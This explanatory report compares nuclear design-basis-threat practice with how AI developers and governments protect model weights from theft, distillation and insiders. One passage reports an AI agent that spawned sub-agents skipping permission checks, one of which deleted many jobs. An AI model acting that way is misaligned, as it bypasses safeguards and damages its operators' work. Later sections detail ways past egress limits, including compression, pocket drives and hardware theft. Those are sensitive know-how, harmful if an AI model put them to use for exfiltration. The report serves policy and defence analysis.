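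Anthropic has an even stronger model, which the report calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Withholding a model keeps customers from misusing it but does not protect it from theft. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it would be "extremely bad" if somebody stole Model 2, and objected that the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

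Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. As Anthropic closes the easier routes to a model without safeguards, for instance by checking customers more strictly, theft becomes more attractive by comparison. This last effect has no real parallel at a reactor, where tighter security does not make the plutonium more attractive to thieves.

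The report lists ten security controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, computers run only approved software, and privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems. At a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 44 hours to copy two terabytes. Like a barrier at a nuclear site, such a limit gives defenders time to respond only if somebody notices the thief. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and did not disclose which six controls they apply to.

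Another incident in the report suggests that noticing is the harder part. An employee whose AI use was not logged by Anthropic gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, a clue that a thief who only wanted to copy something would not have left. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but in August the monitoring still did not cover all employees or all work on the sensitive machines.

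### How strong are the defences?

Other developers make similar promises in more general terms. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that every developer had committed to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. A company can make that promise and still plan only for thieves far less capable than foreign intelligence services.

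Anthropic could fully meet its own ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 is the level for defending against criminal syndicates and insiders, but ASL-3 does not cover theft by employees who have access to the weights.

Whether Anthropic meets its own standard is in dispute. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that it probably does not, because the standard covers corporate espionage teams. Developers run many of their models on other companies' machines, so people who do not work for the developer may have physical access to the hardware that holds the weights. Anthropic's policy requires it to document how its models will be safe on such machines. Outsiders cannot judge how well it has done so, and neither side can settle the dispute in public.

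### Leaks and near misses

The best-known losses of weights started with people the developers had chosen to trust, not with spies. RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked permanently, and perhaps a second. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a model. In both cases the files reached the public, not just one rival. Anthropic took this kind of theft too lightly in its 2025 reasoning about insiders.

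People can also gain unauthorised access to a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. rud.is reports that nobody reached the weights and that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company could not have cut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

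The contractors could still have taken something of lasting value through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects around 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tasks such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. thezvi considered distillation by far the most worrying use of the stolen key, ahead of weapons work. Distillation falls between theft and misuse because the attacker gets an imitation of the model without taking its weights.

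The public record probably understates thefts of weights more than thefts of plutonium. Missing plutonium shows up at the next inventory, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never know unless the copying leaves a trace in the logs or the thief uses the model openly. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and an embarrassed company might also keep quiet for a while.

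### The company as its own regulator

The IAEA lets operators comment on a draft DBT and tell the authority what it would cost, but a public body makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. The people who describe the attackers therefore answer to the company that pays for the defence. In the United States, critics complained that the NRC had softened its DBT after the nuclear industry objected to a draft, and they were able to take the agency to court. An AI developer can soften its own list of attackers without anyone else's permission, unless a law or contract limits it.

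Self-regulation has some advantages. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the IAEA suggests reviewing a DBT every 12 to 18 months. Frequent revision is useful because the asset changes with every new model. Anthropic also publishes which attackers it leaves out, whereas states keep a DBT secret. A foreign intelligence service can learn from the published list that the company does not expect to stop it, though a service capable of the attack would probably have guessed that already.

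Outside checks are limited. Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to external reviewers if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but according to thezvi it did not request one in August. Reviewers could say publicly that the list of attackers is too short, but they have no power to add to it.

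A company is also less able than a government to find out who might attack it. A national threat assessment draws on intelligence services, police and the military, who may know that a foreign unit has begun recruiting engineers. A developer relies on the attacks it sees on its own network and whatever a government chooses to tell it. It may therefore decide not to plan for an attack by a state because the attack seems unlikely, when officials already have evidence that it is under way.

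A state that caps its DBT also takes responsibility, at least on paper, for stopping attackers above the cap. The NRC can leave a hostile aircraft to the air force because both belong to the same government. When Anthropic puts a foreign intelligence service out of scope, it reduces what it promises to defend against, but it has no authority to assign that defence to anyone else.

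## What do governments require and provide against theft of model weights?

A government can order developers to defend against the attackers they leave off their lists, or it can take on that defence itself. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate weight security, but the rules adopted so far do not expressly require a developer to stop a foreign intelligence service. The help that government agencies have publicly offered is mostly advice and warnings.

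### What the law demands of developers

| | Does it cover state attackers? | Who checks? | When must a developer report a theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Only if the developer expects them | The EU's AI Office, largely from the developer's own reports | If it is a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | It names no attackers | The state's Attorney General | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
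| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its rule on weights names no attackers | The Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General | Within 72 hours, if the theft is an incident under the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Its rule on weights names no attackers, but officials might add them | The Commerce Department, outside auditors and licensed assessors | Any theft would count as a critical incident |

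The EU's code comes closest to making each developer write a DBT. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 6.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The developer must also take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

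States therefore fall only under "other". A developer with one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that it did not expect foreign spies. But it must also take measures that meet its goal, and Anthropic has reported that no frontier developer can currently stop the most capable states. A developer that lists such a state promises protection it cannot provide, which gives developers a good reason to read "expected" narrowly.

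The code lists more specific measures. Developers must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, restrict who can enter the data centres and inspect those sites for unauthorised people or devices. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to the weights, and periodically test the integrity of their staff. A developer may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

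The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers the Security Goal, the defences and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study of weight security. Officials can therefore see if a developer has left states off its list of attackers, and ask why, but they do not write the list. Reading a report is also a much weaker check than a mock attack. The code calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but the developer arranges it. The code calls for independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate.

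The duty to protect weights begins during development, but the report may never fall due for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. Developers may also redact whatever their national security laws require. If the US government warned an American company in confidence about a Chinese operation, the company would probably have to withhold the warning from the AI Office.

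California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with their own framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law does not specify how capable an attacker the defences must defeat, though external parties range from a person with a stolen password to a foreign intelligence service.

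The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Tying penalties to the framework also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a developer that leaves state attackers out of its framework does not break the law when a state steals its weights. The law weakens this incentive a little by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

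SB 53's incident-reporting provision would not cover the most likely kind of theft by a foreign state. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model and quietly uses it for espionage may hurt nobody, or at least cause no harm that anyone can trace to the theft. The developer would then have no duty under this provision to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the federal government.

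New York's rule on weights, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, uses the same wording as California's. The law firm Davis Polk noted that New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, but the regulator may turn out to be the larger difference. Amendments signed in March 2026 give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it could plausibly ask developers which attackers they have planned for. It is not yet known whether it will, because the amended Act does not take effect until January 2027.

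### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said the bill would require timely reporting of serious incidents. The government would then learn of thefts that companies detect but that SB 53 allows them not to report.

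Developers would still write their own frameworks, which would have to cover the security of nonpublic weights. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The Under Secretary could in principle use this power to require protection against foreign intelligence services, which would be the nearest American equivalent to a DBT for weights. The scope of the power is debatable, because the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls it "narrow".

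Under the bill, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. The auditor could approve a company with a weak framework, as long as the company followed it. For the largest developers, assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether the framework was adequate. The bill treats protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with weaker security than a less useful one, even though a foreign state would rather steal the more useful model.

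The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. The NRC draws on decades of experience and access to intelligence when it sets the design basis threat for reactors, but a new office with few staff might just copy whatever developers already do to protect their weights.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says it has good provisions on company security but does not describe them, so it is unclear whether they cover state attackers. He is much more critical of how compliance would be checked. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The department would also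 have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. If the draft does not require developers to plan for foreign spies, it is hard to see how officials could add that requirement later.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft was a translation of the company's policy ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows what it is asking for. According to Hashim, both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress passed either bill, its rules on weight security would largely replace the states' rules.

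### The June 2026 executive order

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training the most powerful models to report their physical and cybersecurity measures for protecting weights to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), did not revive the requirement. It makes it US policy to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Weights presumably count as intellectual property, but none of the instructions that follow assigns their protection to an agency.

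Most of the order is about protecting computers that don't belong to AI developers. It directs agencies to strengthen the defences of military and civilian government systems and to help hospitals, banks and utilities get better security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse in which the AI industry can voluntarily work with the government to find and fix software flaws. This may help developers indirectly, since they run some of the same software as everyone else.

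The order's section on frontier models concerns what a model can do to others. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on this access. The conditions are sensible, because early access might give a spy another place to steal from, but they don't protect the copies on the developer's own servers.

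The order also requires the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which would include a thief who used an AI agent to reach a developer's weights. It lists the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, but not the one on economic espionage. Prosecution may deter a freelance hacker or an employee, but it has less effect on an intelligence officer who never leaves his own country.

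A developer could not hold the government to any of this in court, because the order expressly creates no enforceable rights against the United States.

### Copying a model through its answers

The clearest public example of agencies helping developers concerns distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier writes questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as debugging software, and sends them to the model through the ordinary customer interface. It discards the poor answers and trains its own model to produce answers similar to the rest. The new model has different weights, may have a different design, and learns mainly the skills that the questions covered.

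Suppose a company sends a model 10 million questions and receives 500 tokens in reply to each. It ends up with 5 billion tokens, or about 20 gigabytes of text, which is 1% of the size of a two-terabyte set of weights. Even if a developer secured its weights perfectly, others could still copy its model's abilities this way, because the developer sells answers.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of distilling American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer, drawing on a Financial Times report, wrote that the White House would share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

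The details followed on 8 September in an advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for civilian cyber defence. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide where a request comes from. The advisory also accuses them of buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

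The agencies judged that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than accusing the government of ordering it. In DBT terms, the attackers are well-funded companies that a state probably tolerates, and they may not need any of the state's own capabilities.

Some details in the agencies' account are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and link it to the models R1 and V3, but the American models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or the dates may be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These details do not undermine the main allegation, but not every entry in the lists is equally reliable.

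The agencies recommended three immediate actions, all of them for American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum limit.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less to them.
3. Share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each.

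Altering answers is the riskiest of these methods. A legitimate customer who sends many unusual requests would get worse answers without knowing why, so the risk depends on how often the developer suspects the wrong people.

The agencies are less clear about their own role. Their summary calls for a "coordinated response" with information-sharing between government, industry and allied countries, but does not assign this work to any particular agency. The advisory is useful because it names the companies and describes their methods, and no single developer can see all of a campaign that also targets its rivals. But it is public, so the accused companies can read it too.

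None of the three actions would do much against an engineer copying the weights onto a drive. The episode shows that intelligence agencies are willing to name foreign firms and warn a whole industry, which would also be valuable against weight theft. It gives little indication of whether they would step in during a theft.

### Advice, testing and vetting

In April 2024 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies jointly recommended that organisations running AI systems keep the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of their network. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises businesses on spies, insiders and physical security. Such advice can be very good, but companies decide whether to follow it and pay for whatever they do.

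Both governments also test models, the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, and Britain through the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the American testers found that an attacker could take control of the computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI fixed the problem. But testing a product does not check the security of the building and network where its weights are stored. To check that, government testers would have to act as a foreign intelligence service and try to steal the weights. The British institute could not compel a company to accept such a test because it has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the EU code note in their statement.

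Nuclear operators get the most routine help from the state with vetting. American law requires reactor operators to send the FBI the fingerprints of people who need unescorted access, for a criminal history check. The EU code tells AI developers to carry out background checks but leaves them to find the information, and SB 53 has no rule on vetting. A criminal record check would not expose a well-prepared spy, who is likely to have a clean record. Exposing one takes access to intelligence, which companies seldom have.

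SB 53 also puts most of the responsibility for incident response on the developer. The developer must report a covered incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The Office of Emergency Services must then review the report, but the law does not require it to help the company remove the intruder or find the stolen copy. By contrast, armed police come to a reactor site when the operator calls for help.

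### Hiring former spies

Developers have responded by recruiting people from US intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on its board. The company has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separates its public meeting rooms from its private ones.

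Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. In a filing before its stock market listing, the company reported that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and warned that states and competitors might pressure employees. The intelligence recruits are working on the threat of employees compromised by a state, which Anthropic's security policy still puts out of scope.

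Former officers know how foreign services recruit an engineer or plant a microphone, and they know whom to call at their old agency, but they no longer have its legal powers. A former NSA analyst at OpenAI cannot intercept a foreign service's messages, and a former FBI agent cannot get a search warrant for an employee's home. New intelligence reaches the company only if current officials decide to share it and somebody there has the clearance to receive it.

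Hiring officers from government agencies also helps the companies that can afford it, but it leaves fewer officers in the agencies that might protect all developers. A smaller company whose model is nearly as capable may have only the public advisories to rely on.

### Has any government accepted the duty?

None of these measures commits a government to defend model weights above a stated level. The EU code mentions RAND's study only as guidance for developers, and it assigns no public authority to defend against threats beyond the developer's Security Goal. California and New York regulate developers without promising them protection. The federal government comes closest to a commitment with the policy statement in the June order and its reported offer to share information about distillation. Neither specifies which attackers the government will stop or which agency must try to stop them.

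An intelligence agency may have promised more in private. Governments keep their DBTs secret, and an agreement to protect one company's weights could be just as sensitive. But if only one developer and a few officials knew about the agreement, the other developers could not learn from it which attackers they have to plan for.

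## Could a state defend model weights as it defends a reactor?

No government has publicly promised to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a developer's weights. A state can defend a reactor by sending armed people to outfight the attackers, but this would not stop a thief who copies weights from another continent, because there would be nobody at the site to fight. Most of the other methods a government has work before the copying starts or after it ends.

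### Nothing to chase

Gunmen who attack a reactor set off sensors at the fence, so police know where to go. Someone stealing model weights over the network may log in from abroad with an employee's password, and the only sign may be slightly more outgoing traffic than usual, which staff might not examine for weeks.

The loss of model weights is also permanent. A vault holds a fixed amount of plutonium, and border guards can detect its radiation. When German police seized about 360 grams of smuggled plutonium at Munich airport in 1994, the smugglers no longer had it. Police who seize a server with stolen weights cannot know whether it held the only copy. A developer can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was cheap and effective in tests. A watermark would help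 a government decide whom to blame, but it would not recover the model.

A state can still restrict how widely the thief uses the copy by limiting access to chips, which is the nearest equivalent to closing the road before thieves can drive off with plutonium. Holding two terabytes of weights in memory takes only 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while serving millions of users takes many thousands. Export controls may keep a thief from getting thousands of chips, but probably not from getting 25.

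Weights lose their value much faster than plutonium. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, so a defence that holds for two years provides much of the protection the weights need. But guarding the weights is not enough, according to the same RAND study, because the techniques behind this progress are in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation.

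A reactor stays in one place, but developers keep copies of their weights in many data centres, which often belong to other companies. Some are abroad. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, where the FBI cannot simply send agents if an alarm goes off. Suppose a developer stores a model at 20 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Twenty reactors would also carry more risk than one, but an attack on the weakest would leave the other 19 intact. A thief who copies the weights from the weakest data centre has the whole model, however well the other sites are defended.

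One way to make weights easier to guard is to house them more like a reactor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, proposes keeping the most important models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody could enter alone, and somebody would have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material was lying open, or 15 if it was locked away. The task force's contributors include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI.

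Such protection would greatly restrict a developer's work. According to the draft, training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible. The draft is mainly for models that do research inside the company, and Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, left open whether a developer could run models for customers at all under SL5. A power company, by contrast, can guard its reactor and still sell electricity.

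### How long two terabytes take

The rule for a nuclear site is that the delay remaining after detection must exceed the response time. It applies to weights too, with the time needed to send the file as the delay. As an illustration, take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. It fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits:

- At 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
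- At 10 megabits per second, sending it takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

If staff notice the faster transfer after 3 hours, they have 1.4 hours left to stop it. Cutting the connection within 30 minutes of noticing would keep about a fifth of the file from leaving. That may be enough, since Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a whole one. An engineer who first reads the logs the next morning would be too late. With the slower connection, staff could take two weeks to notice and still have more than four days to stop the transfer.

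The response is also much easier than at a reactor, because one unarmed person can disconnect a cable. That person works for the developer or the data centre and may already be in the building, so even a very fast government unit would add little at this point.

Limiting outgoing data, which engineers call egress limiting, delays a thief as a thick wall does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this works because weights are much larger than a model's normal output. An answer of 500 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes, so 2 terabytes of weights would be the size of a billion such answers.

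Unlike a wall, a limit on outgoing network data still restricts attackers who find an unguarded way in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on each enclave's connection, which would hold even if all the software defences failed.

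Speed limits do little against a thief who is never noticed. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could take almost 40 terabytes in a year, enough for nearly 20 copies of the model. To keep a year's traffic below 2 terabytes, the developer would have to set the limit at about 0.5 megabits per second.

Such low limits are hard to accept for a developer that serves customers. A connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 54 million of those short text answers a day, which might be enough for a modest business but not for the largest chatbots, and images and video need far more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the developer could compress the text, or let customers talk only to a weaker model, which sends a few questions to the stronger one and receives very short replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends also blocking any message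 a server sends that is not a reply to an incoming request.

### Ways past the limit

A thief can make the file smaller. Brown and colleagues report that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 costs little performance if the thief can afford some retraining afterwards. At 10 megabits per second, 18.5 days would shrink to about 28 hours at the lower factor and 4.4 hours at the higher one. They also use a simple formula for the chance of getting away with the theft:

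P(success) = (1 − p)ᵀ

Here p is the chance that defenders detect the thief on any one day, and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, a thief who needs 18.5 days succeeds about 39% of the time, and one who needs 28 hours succeeds about 94% of the time.

The sixteenfold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues found indirect evidence that larger models compress even better, but they did not test a frontier model. A developer that sets its limit by the full size of the file may still have much less time than it thinks. Better explosives similarly shorten the delay at a reactor, but a thief who wants a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, and no new algorithm will reduce that amount.

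An insider can get around a limit on network transfers by carrying the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. Harold Martin, a contractor with a security clearance at the NSA and other agencies, took classified material home for about 20 years. When the FBI arrested him in 2016, investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, 25 times the size of the model in the example, though not all of it was classified.

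A thief could also steal the hardware. Good encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security features of commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks, and that chipmakers need years to add such protection. But armed police would be most useful against this kind of weight theft, because a burglary at a data centre is visible and local, and the burglars have to get away with the hardware.

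### Powers that only a state has

The table lists what a state could contribute against the other kinds, and the closest thing a company can do by itself.

| State power | When it mostly helps | What a company can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | Before an attack | Monitor its own network and buy reports from security firms |
| Clearance investigations | Before | Search lawful records and interview applicants and referees |
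| Disruption of attackers' systems | Before or during | Block them on its own network |
| Prosecution | After | Dismiss or sue the thief |
| Sanctions | After | Refuse to do business |
| Retaliation | After, though the threat may deter | Nothing comparable |

Foreign intelligence is probably the most valuable of these, because it can reveal an operation before the developer's own sensors could. Under the delay rule, the state can do little to shorten the response, but it can make detection earlier. In the best-known example, from 2014, the Dutch intelligence service was watching a Russian hacking group from inside the group's own network, according to Dutch press reports. It warned the Americans that the hackers were getting into the State Department, and the Americans and the hackers then fought over the department's unclassified email system for about 24 hours. A company could not lawfully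 have obtained that warning by itself.

Such access is rare, and agencies do not always share what they learn, because a warning may reveal how they learned it. The NSA also focuses on foreign targets and cannot freely watch networks inside the United States. Foreign hackers can exploit this by renting American servers.

A state can also interfere with equipment that attackers use. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI used a court order to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese hackers were using to hide their traffic. A developer that broke into somebody else's router to do the same would be committing a crime.

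Prosecution works best against people the state can arrest. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 confidential documents on chip design and whom prosecutors could charge in California, where he lived. Investigators can occasionally lure even a foreign intelligence officer to a place where he can be arrested. In 2017, Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, was cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation. With the company's help, the FBI had the engineer play along until Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him, and Belgian police arrested Xu. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, though the United States reportedly sent him home in a prisoner exchange two years later. The case is a good model for weight theft because the company and the state each did something the other could not, and they did it before Xu got the data he wanted.

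Sanctions and retaliation are less certain. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important of the possible measures. Deterrence requires the government to detect the theft, identify the thief and be willing to respond, and it can fail at each step. It is also hard for a government to threaten severe punishment for something it does itself. After Chinese hackers stole the records of millions of US federal employees, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said in 2015 that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same if given the chance.

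Threats can still have some effect. Later that year, facing possible American sanctions, China agreed not to support the hacking of companies for commercial advantage. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement.

### How well do governments guard their own secrets?

The stolen records belonged to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept the files of people who had applied for security clearances. In 2014 its staff discovered one intruder, watched him for two months and removed him. By then a second had got in with a contractor's password. OPM did not find him until April 2015, after he had copied the background investigation files of 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The files covered debts, drug use, mental health and foreign relatives, which a foreign intelligence service would want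 to know about before approaching an employee.

Vetting AI engineers would create records that are themselves a target, which slightly weakens the case for it. Private vetting has the same problem. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would have employees complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form whose contents the intruder stole from OPM, so each developer would hold a smaller collection of similar records.

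The NSA's loss is closer to a theft of weights. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing secret hacking tools that the agency had developed. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Microsoft fixed the most dangerous of the flaws in March 2017, a month before the group released the tool that exploited it, but many organisations had not installed the fix. North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack that May, which disrupted hospitals across England, and Russian hackers used it in the costlier NotPetya attack in June. Something similar could happen if somebody published a frontier model that was good at hacking.

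The Salt Typhoon intrusions are weaker evidence about the government's own defences, because most of the networks were private. Officials disclosed in late 2024 that these Chinese hackers had got into at least nine American telecommunications companies. But the hackers also spent much of 2024 inside the network of one state's Army National Guard, and the agencies responsible for catching foreign spies did not keep them out of the systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, which could reveal whom those agencies were watching.

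A fourth case concerns Anthropic's model Mythos. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was speaking at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026), and he attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The four witnesses came from an industry association, two think tanks and a research institute, so none of them was in a position to confirm it.

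The remark spread online as news of a real break-in. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who had quoted Warner, issued a correction saying the test was an authorised exercise. An official then said more cautiously, in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

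If a model can quickly find weaknesses in classified systems, moving its weights onto such systems does not make the weights safe, at least until the government has fixed the weaknesses found in the tests. The model being protected is also a tool for attacking the systems that protect it. A foreign intelligence service that stole it could use it against another developer, or against the government that had failed to protect the first developer.

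Governments may still be better at this than companies, because failures become public and most successes do not. The OPM files were on an unclassified network, and the telecommunications companies ran their own networks. The most secure government networks have no connection to the internet, and few companies work under comparable rules. The record suggests that states can make remote theft much harder where they accept great inconvenience, but that they have serious trouble with insiders and with the many ordinary systems where they do not accept it.

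A government that took on the defence of weights would also need many of the same specialists as CISA. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), said the agency had cut nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025. Within a month of that release, the Trump administration pledged to rehire 600 people, a step Warner welcomed in the *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026).

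### Defence contractors

The United States already has a way to protect secrets that private companies hold. A company that wants to work on a classified weapon needs a facility clearance, and its staff need personal ones. The government writes the security rules, investigates the people and inspects the sites. The company runs the defence from day to day, appoints a security officer, monitors its staff for insider threats and reports suspicious approaches by foreigners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees more than 10,000 such sites. If the agency finds serious failings, it can withdraw a company's clearance, and the company then loses its classified work.

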